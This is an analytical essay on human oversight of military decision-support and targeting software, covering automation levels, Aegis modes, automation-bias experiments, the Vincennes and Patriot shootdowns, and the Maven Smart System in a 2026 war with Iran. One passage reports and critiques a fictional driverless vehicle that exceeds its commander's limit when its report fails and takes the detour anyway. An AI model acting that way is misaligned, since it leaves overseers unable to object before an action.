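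The prototype display plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so that officers could see at a glance whether it had climbed or descended. It also listed the evidence for and against a track being hostile, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to reach either conclusion. A timeline showed which responses were due, such as a radio warning, and how long the crew had left for each. A priority list kept the most important tracks in view while officers dealt with something else.

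*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins, 1996) reports a test in which eight expert teams worked through demanding simulated peacekeeping scenarios in coastal waters, using their existing system either alone or with the prototype decision support system. With the prototype, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

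The participants were experienced officers doing realistic work, which makes the test more informative than many experiments with students, but there were only eight teams. The comparison also tested the whole display at once, so the results don't show which part helped. More defensive actions are a benefit only if they are the right ones, though the researchers counted actions against threats they had written into the scenarios.

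The prototype made the evidence easier to use and left the decision to the officers. It used none of the machine learning in today's products. Its list of evidence against each interpretation is the feature most worth copying. A frigate display with the same feature would show "nobody has confirmed the contact" next to "possible submarine" whenever the contact appeared.

### From advice to automatic action

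The usual vocabulary for how much a machine does comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For decisions and actions, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with a colleague:

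| Level | What the computer does | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual | Planners compare tows on a paper chart |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Lists all options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Advice only | The ranked plans for the frigate |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Consent required | A missile launch that needs an officer's order |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time | Action unless vetoed | A launch that an officer can stop during a countdown |
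| 7 to 10 | Acts, then always informs the person (7), informs on request (8), informs if its program calls for it (9), or ignores the person (10) | Automatic | Quarantine of a suspect application in the Army's NGC2 |

People often call level 5 "human in the loop" and level 6 "human on the loop", because at level 6 the person watches and can intervene. Some writers add "near the loop" for systems that bring a person in or leave them watching, depending on circumstances. These phrases describe the decision but little of the work that leads up to it. At level 5, software could automatically fuse the reports, drop the weak contacts and choose which plans to display before a person consents.

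Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They would choose the level of automation mainly by its effects on human performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. By these criteria, ranking spare parts and launching missiles need different levels of automation even if the same algorithm does both.

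#### Modes of the Aegis system

Aegis, the combat system aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Its crew can prepare "doctrine statements", which are rules that tell the system how to treat tracks with a certain speed, height, position or identity. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018):

- **Manual:** a person directly controls the engagement of each track.
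- **Semi-Auto:** the system works out how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the system does more of the preparation, but still fires only after a person acts.
- **Auto-Special:** the system fires at any track that meets the conditions unless a person stops it.

Semi-Auto and Auto SM roughly match level 5. Auto-Special is closest to level 6, although Aegis doesn't guarantee the crew a set amount of time to veto. An attack like the one on the frigate leaves two minutes in total, and the system may fire early in that period.

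P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives a different list of modes for the early Aegis: semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. In his account, people using "automatic special" set the priorities and the computer decided how to meet them, while "casualty" mode did whatever would keep the ship from being hit. The two books may describe different versions of the system, or one account may be simplified. Either way, the name of a mode is a poor guide to who decides, so an officer taking over a watch needs to know which tracks the system will fire at if nobody intervenes.

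Crews can also mix modes. One doctrine statement might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects coming from the sea, while another requires consent to fire at anything that could be an airliner. The crew therefore makes an important decision when it writes these conditions, hours before an attack. During the attack, the officer at the stop control may have only seconds to notice that the conditions were wrong.

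### Approval gate or prior intent?

Some designers, including Braga and colleagues, want a person to approve each consequential step. Others want the commander to state intent and limits beforehand and let the software act within them.

The case for approval gates is that relevant information can arrive after permission has been given. Suppose the fleet commander authorises the escorts to attack any submarine within ten nautical miles of the frigate. Twenty hours later, the intelligence staff learn that an allied submarine is crossing the area. An officer who has to approve each attack may connect this news with the contact on the screen, but software with prior permission will keep applying the old limit until somebody changes it.

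Approval gates can also catch mistakes in the limits. If somebody typed 100 nautical miles instead of 10, an approving officer may notice at the first strange proposal, whereas automatic software could repeat the error many times. Each approval also links an action to a specific person, which makes it easier to establish afterwards who decided and on what evidence.

Opponents reply that software may leave few options open to the person who approves an action. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University make this argument in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. By the time software requests approval for a strike, they write, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. The frigate's staff could face the same problem if one program has sent the patrol aircraft south and another has released an escort to the convoy. An officer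 who must then approve the tow has no search aircraft and only one escort.

More gates would restore those choices but leave less time for each approval. At fifty approvals an hour, one officer has 72 seconds for each. Annett and Giordano would instead turn the commander's intent into limits and weights that shape everything the software does. They describe the software's behaviour as a spectrum, with slow changes such as intent and policy at one end and quick reactions to local conditions at the other. A weighting function would preserve the slow part and strengthen or weaken the quick part according to the situation.

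This picture is appealing, but somebody still has to do the difficult job of turning "save the frigate without losing an escort" into a weighting function, and the essay doesn't show how. The spectrum also fits some orders badly. Policy is among the slow changes in the model, but a ceasefire is a policy that may take effect in a minute and must override everything else at once.

#### Meaningful human command

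Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete version of prior intent in *Meaningful Human Command*. The debate about autonomous weapons has centred for years on "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues describe such control as a supervisory relationship in which a person understands the system well enough and has enough time to intervene. They would replace it with meaningful human command, in which a machine acts on its own within the commander's intent.

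In mission command, which Western armed forces already use with people, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. Hepworth and colleagues take this as their model and see two reasons to extend it to machines: an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on, and constant supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

They illustrate the idea with an invented evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away. The commander turns to a driverless ground vehicle, which offers three routes:

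- **Fastest:** across open ground, with the highest risk of detection.
- **Partly covered:** under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and possible obstacles.
- **Concealed:** the lowest risk of detection, but slow, steep and demanding on the vehicle's energy.

The commander chooses the second route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

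Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within the vehicle's limit, so it only informs the commander. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message failed, and takes the detour anyway. The commander gets the news partway through the detour and approves it.

The example shows how a commander can give software useful freedom without describing every turn. It also involves more human control than the argument suggests, because the commander compares three plans, selects one and sets the conditions for a report. The evacuation therefore starts only after the commander approves a plan. A supervisor with enough information and time to intervene would do much the same.

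The detour is harder to defend as a general rule. The vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could object, and Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative because the commander later agreed. On a one-hour trip, the excess was just over a minute. If the only detour had doubled the travel time or passed through a village, the same reasoning could have led to a much worse result. The order specified when the vehicle should report, but not what it should do if the report failed.

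Mission command doesn't transfer completely to machines either. Hepworth and colleagues accept an earlier assessment that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that commander's intent applies only in some contexts. Nimitz could rely on his captains, who shared the same training, to judge what counted as a "good prospect" of doing the enemy greater damage, but somebody has to translate that phrase into a number or a rule for software. They also discuss a related proposal by Devitt, borrowed from medicine, that commanders write directives in advance, much as patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak.

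Neither school has tested its proposal against the other's. The evacuation is fictional, Annett and Giordano report no trial, and Braga and colleagues have not yet built a prototype. A fair experiment would give crews the same scenario under both arrangements, change an important fact halfway through and cut the link without warning.

Until somebody tests this, the stronger design for the frigate uses each method where its weakness does the least damage. Limits set in advance suit actions that a later order can undo, such as changing a search pattern or moving a fuel delivery. A gate suits attacks, the release of an escort that would take hours to return, and any change to the limits themselves. For missiles two minutes away, an officer has to pass the gate beforehand by approving the exact conditions for automatic fire and the time when that permission expires. The order should also cover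 a failure of the link to the fleet headquarters. In that case, the senior escort captain decides when to start the tow, and the software ashore may not release either escort to the convoy.

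## Do people rely on the advice too much or too little?

An approval gate protects a commander only if the person approving recommendations can tell good ones from bad. People show both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice. For example, the frigate's staff might start the tow because the software ranks it first, even though the patrol aircraft's report of a submarine is on the same screen. Automation bias can also lead a person to do nothing because the software gave no warning. If the submarine alert never sounds, the staff might not open the aircraft's report. An officer who ignores an accurate fuel forecast and uses a less accurate rule of thumb shows algorithm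 aversion.

Refusing to use software for a task can be sound judgment rather than aversion. Colonel Bell told Breaking Defense that language models were poor at developing courses of action, but he still used them for other staff work. If he was right about their weakness, he relied on them about as much as he should have. A staff can also rely on software too much and too little on the same day, by accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good forecast.

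### What pushes people one way or the other

Accurate software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 good recommendations has little reason to expect a bad one next. But people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally highly reliable, according to research reviewed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

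People check the software's advice less when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. An officer with ten seconds can't open the report behind an alert and has to choose between the software's answer and a first impression. Self-confidence affects that choice. Horowitz and Kahn cite experiments in which people who doubted their own ability relied on AI, while very confident people could reject its advice unfairly. The same pressure might therefore lead an unsure junior watch officer to accept too much of the advice and a confident senior one to reject too much of it.

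Experience with AI also has a complicated effect. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to overestimate their understanding, and people who know a lot to recognise when to check its advice.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested this idea on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

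In most rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either having completed extensive testing and training or still going through it. Participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

When an AI advised them, people with the least AI background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the hard rounds, which hid more of the aircraft, but these rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. People followed a human more readily than an AI when both were described as well tested, but they followed the AI more readily when it was described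 as still in testing and the human as still in training.

These figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. A decision aid is meant to help people correct wrong answers. People with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers most often (the 25% peak), but some of them changed to the right answer.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment, all 25 or younger and with some university education. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

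| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as the study counts it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful, because the percentages in the second row include trials with good advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The third row's figures are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

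The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the survey questions, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

The study doesn't establish that the academy's lessons on AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. In the statistical model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has little evidence to weigh against the AI's advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public came from nine countries and took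 the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus.

The aversion figures need much more caution. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials before any such selection, nearly the number in the table. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many cadets who were right at first, received advice that agreed with them and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

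The advice was also right only about half the time, so a cadet who could identify most of the aircraft would have done better by ignoring it. Rejecting advice is a mistake only when the machine is more accurate than the person. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether people follow bad advice, but weak evidence about whether they reject advice they should take.

Neither group resembles a fleet commander. The cadets spent a few seconds on each picture and no lives depended on their answers, whereas a commander hears a plan that staff may have worked on for hours. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow found that military personnel and cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. Survey answers may not match behaviour on watch, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers.

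### Officers at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe officers using AI in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one wargame, a team on a course for theatre army staff had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions.

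Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, which the team realised thirty minutes into play. One member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the members stayed close to the first answer even after they had reason to move away from it. They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

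The other exercise produced something closer to an error of omission. Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned Taiwan, and the software's output didn't mention it either. An experienced facilitator noticed the gap. However, the strategists' final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it.

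Wilcox and Metcalf argue from this that generative AI's design prevents it from drawing the kind of inference an unprecedented situation requires. One missed topic is too little evidence for such a broad claim, and they don't report whether anyone asked the software what the group had left out. They call their evidence anecdotal, and they had no matched team without AI for comparison. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. The wargame is still a useful warning, because these were army officers working on a plan, and one of them deferred to the software after the team had found the flaw.

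### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and recorded accurate data. The airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned air route, but the crew came to believe that it was a fighter descending towards them.

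The mistake began when an operator saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aircraft send these codes in reply to an electronic query. The operator had selected the airliner on his console, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around the airport while the airliner flew on. The investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew entered "F-14" in the system, which made a guess look like a confirmed identification.

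When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the altitude reports went wrong too. A petty officer announced that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the people reporting to him. The captain fired when the airliner was at almost 13,000 feet. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

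About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of the possible threat for less than four minutes. A gun had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at high speed to keep the other gun on the boats. Two medical specialists helped the investigators understand why the crew's memories differed from the recordings. The report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. It used the term "scenario fulfillment" for fitting new evidence to a story one already believes.

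Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude alone would have settled the matter. The airliner was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings, and a hostile aircraft could have attacked from the same altitude.

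The investigation contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who cite the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft and that people still had to make that judgement. The crew had no correct recommendation to reject, and they either misread correct data or didn't look at it.

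Crowe recommended that the large shared display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because it could not show altitude in real time. He also wanted it to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

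### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

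That trust had some basis. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. A largely automatic procedure also makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a slow reply could let a missile through. But in Iraq those nine missiles arrived over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

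Even a small error rate becomes dangerous with so many friendly aircraft flying. Suppose the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile in one of every 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets.

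The operators also had few ways to check the software. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries did not reliably share information with other radars, and the board wrote that one could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. In a separate incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy system. Nobody on the ground died, but poor identification had caused a mistake without any Patriot recommendation.

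The board recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training, along with better identification equipment and shared data. This is nearly the reverse of the Vincennes remedy, because the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their data system, while the Patriot crews needed to doubt theirs and have another source to consult. A general order to trust the machine less could have made the Vincennes crew even more confident in their own interpretation, and an order to trust it more would not have helped the Tornado.

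Giving operators more control is also risky. On the Vincennes, people made the identification, passed on the altitude and decided to fire, all under the kind of stress a Patriot crew would face. More authority helps only if operators also have time and better evidence.

### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A human reviewer stops 30 of the wrong ones but also rejects 45 of the right ones. The final decision is correct in 885 cases (855 + 30), so the review lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

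The reviewer may still be worth having, because one kind of error can do much more harm than the other. If accepting a wrong recommendation counts as ten points of harm and rejecting a right one counts as one, the program alone causes 100 × 10, or 1,000 points. With the reviewer, the total is 70 × 10 + 45, or 745. These weights might suit a planned strike, where a wrong acceptance can kill civilians and a wrong rejection usually means checking the target again.

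If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection each count as one point of loss, as they might in some missile defence, the reviewer raises the loss from 100 to 115. The reviewer reduces the loss only if a wrong acceptance counts more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong rejection.

Better software also changes the answer. In the table, the penalties are still ten and one, and the reviewer is still assumed to stop 30% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of right ones.

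| Per 1,000 recommendations | 90% right, no reviewer | 90% right, reviewer | 99% right, no reviewer | 99% right, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones accepted | 100 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Right ones rejected | 0 | 45 | 0 | about 50 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 88.5% | 99% | about 94% |
| Loss | 1,000 | 745 | 100 | about 120 |

When the software is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer does more harm than good, because few mistakes are left to catch and there are many good recommendations to reject. Under these assumptions, this happens whenever the software's error rate is below about 1.6%. The reviewer would probably also catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes if people check less carefully after a long run of good advice.

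Keeping a human in the loop can therefore ensure that an action waits for someone's consent, but not that the person will notice a mistake or that the combined decisions will be more accurate than the software's alone. To find out what its reviewers add, a force has to measure both how often they accept bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. It could do this in exercises by mixing known mistakes into the recommendations and counting both kinds of error.

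### Which remedies help?

Training is the most common proposal. A political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the Patriot case shows that its content matters, since operators there had learned to trust the software. A short introduction to AI might even increase automation bias, because people with a little AI background in the nine-country experiment followed the AI more readily than people with none. That experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, so the result is only a reason to test courses before relying on them.

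Wilcox and Metcalf propose that planners should make a model fail during their own training before they use it in operations. This seems more useful than a lecture about AI, because officers would see how that tool fails. For the frigate's staff, an instructor could delete from the data the time needed to rig the tow and see whether anyone notices that the recommended plan has become impossible.

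A forced delay gives people time to think, but the Vincennes case shows that this may not be enough. The captain's air-defence adviser asked to engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles. The captain waited because the ship had detected no radar signals to support the identification. While he waited, false reports that the aircraft was descending began to come in, and the adviser did not check them against the console in front of him. A delay should therefore come with a task, such as reading the original report or asking another ship. Delays suit planned strikes much better than defence against a missile two minutes away.

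Showing contrary evidence is more promising, provided people see it without having to search. The airliner's true altitude was on the consoles, and one officer aboard the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but neither changed the decision. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much effort could increase misplaced trust. The TADMUS display listed evidence for and against, which gave officers something specific to check.

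People can also record their own judgement before they see the software's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend this because they saw the team anchor on Donovan's plan. The frigate's planners could write down a preferred plan and an estimate of the submarine risk before opening the ranked list. If their estimate is 20% and the software's is 40%, they have a specific disagreement to investigate.

The experiments don't show how much it helps to record an answer before seeing the advice. Everyone in the nine-country and West Point studies answered first, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording an answer may also make people defend it, which would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues warn that reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the other, so a trial of any remedy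 should measure both.

### When reviewers lose the skill to check

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer could do the work without the software. An Army briefing after the 2003 shootdowns raised doubts about this for Patriot. For 12 years the Army had trained the officers who control the batteries to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and as a result some of the skills they needed to follow all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This shows that a force can lose a skill over years without noticing until a war requires it. But the briefing blamed the focus of the training, so it doesn't prove that automation by itself wears skills away.

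A loss of skill would make the reviewer in the example less valuable even if the approval gate stayed in place. If the reviewer stopped 15 of the 100 wrong recommendations instead of 30, and still rejected 45 right ones, the loss would rise from 745 to 895. If the reviewer stopped fewer than five, the program would do better alone. The procedure would look the same in every case because a trained officer would still be reviewing each recommendation.

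Wilcox and Metcalf advise staff officers to stop using AI whenever it erodes their understanding of the plan, and to work without it until they understand the plan again. But officers may not notice that they understand the plan less well. Regular exercises without the software would be a more dependable check, since the staff would have to produce a plan for the frigate from the charts, fuel reports and intelligence themselves. They would lose some of the time the software saves, but the commander would find out whether they can still do the work.

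## What is known from real operations?

Organisers of an exercise can mix bad advice with good and count how often a staff accepts the bad, but armed forces rarely publish their records from real wars. Public information comes from officials, manufacturers and unnamed sources, many of whom have a stake in the software's reputation. The American Maven Smart System has the fullest public record, largely because of the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

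### Maven, from drone video to command platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said some analysts spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies. Engineers trained computer-vision models to search the video and point analysts to objects of interest. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir replaced it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

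Recognition alone helped little while analysts still moved results between separate screens by hand. The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, puts data from different sources on one map. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said staffs used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His figures are recalled rather than measured, but they fit what Halton and Reiffen describe in naval headquarters.

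In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike goes through these steps:

1. A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video.
2. A person checks the label.
3. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result on the same screen.

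The third step is the weapon-assignment problem again. The demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, have no separate step for legal review or for checking for civilians, though staff may do this work elsewhere. Stanley said in March 2026 that one system now covers everything from identifying a target to "actioning" it, according to DefenseScoop (2026). This saves much copying between systems, but it also removes some of the pauses in which a second person used to handle the data.

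Maven's newer tools use large language models. An analyst can ask questions about the data in ordinary language, and the model can search thousands of detections for patterns. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published how either figure was calculated.

An assessment of the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Even if the comparison is rough, that is a large reduction in staff. But the quoted passage gives no error rate, and a cell of 20 has fewer people who might recognise a mistake. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".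 The evidence it presents is about speed and staffing, so the claim about rigor and judgment remains unproven.

### A permanent program with more than 100,000 users

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own budget line, by the end of September. Oversight was to move within 30 days from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office, and the Army was to handle future contracts with Palantir, according to the Reuters story *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026). The contract had already grown from $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of about $1.3 billion a year later.

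The order may also change what Maven is for. A former senior defence official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), said that a platform for sharing intelligence and one through which commanders direct forces are "two fundamentally different things". The same official expected that if Palantir's product became the single command platform, the Pentagon would be locked into it for a decade. Emelia Probasco of CSET thought permanent status would push the services to organise training and maintenance, but worried that it might stifle a product that had grown quickly because it had so little structure.

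Progress since then is hard to judge. In August the Pentagon appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury to direct the program. Sources told DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed little about how far Maven had moved beyond scattered deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

Even the number of users is uncertain. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Stanley told Congress in May that there were over 50,000 users and that the number had increased fourfold. If he meant since the war began, there were about 12,500 users in February, a quarter of Mazol's figure for January. The two officials may have been counting different things. For example, one may have counted accounts and the other people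 who log in.

The Marine Corps shows how large that difference can be. Its earlier Maven licence covered only certain commands and one classified network. Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, can get accounts on any network it is authorised to use. Yet about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, according to Terrill. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* lists tools for managing sensors and weapons in maritime fires among the applications available to them.

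Much of the daily use is more routine than targeting. Transportation Command uses Maven for logistics, and since July every Marine unit has had to file its operational reports through a Maven application called ODIN. Terrill (2026) explains in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that Marines enter structured data points instead of writing a narrative, and AI tools combine the entries for commanders. Structured entries are easier to combine, but the form needs a field where Marines can record any doubts about what they report.

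NATO finalised a contract for its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement, according to DefenseScoop. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes a year later that the alliance was installing it in all its operational headquarters, including Joint Force Command Norfolk. The system met all of the command's requirements on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It also has security approval for exercises and missions on NATO's classified network. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, the centre used it to automate the script and the opposing force's responses. These technical milestones and exercise uses don't show how the NATO version would perform in a war. Poland signed a national contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski's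 *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

### Twenty-one targets an hour

Terrill reports that US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that senior officials said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

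Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour, or one every three minutes. That rate alone doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review different targets at the same time. At that rate, 200 people working separately could spend nine and a half hours on each target, while five people would have 14 minutes.

Staffs also prepare many targets before a war. If they had reviewed 1,500 of the 2,000 by the first day, they would have had 500 left for the next 96 hours, or about five an hour. Officials' totals for other periods suggest that early preparation mattered. The first 24 hours included more than 1,000 targets, and Harper quotes Stanley's total of 13,000 for 38 days. The table treats these rounded figures as exact.

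| Period | Targets struck | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 |
| Next 72 hours | 1,000 | 14 |
| Following 34 days | 11,000 | 13 |

The rate fell by two-thirds after the first day and then hardly changed. A stock of prepared targets would explain this pattern, but so would having many missiles and aircraft ready to attack together on the first day. Under either explanation, it is unclear how much of the rate is due to Maven. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but that comparison is fair only if both cases involve the same number of weapons and equally prepared target lists.

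Stanley also told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both can be true if, for example, software finds a possible target in seconds while several headquarters take hours to agree on who attacks it and when. He didn't say how long a person spent examining the evidence, which is the figure most relevant to a mistaken strike.

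The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing how many people reviewed targets and when each person opened and approved each file. It would also have to count the strikes that hit the wrong thing, because hitting a target does not show that it was correctly identified.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military assessment had found the United States responsible. A formal investigation followed, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon hasn't released it and declines to comment.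 By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

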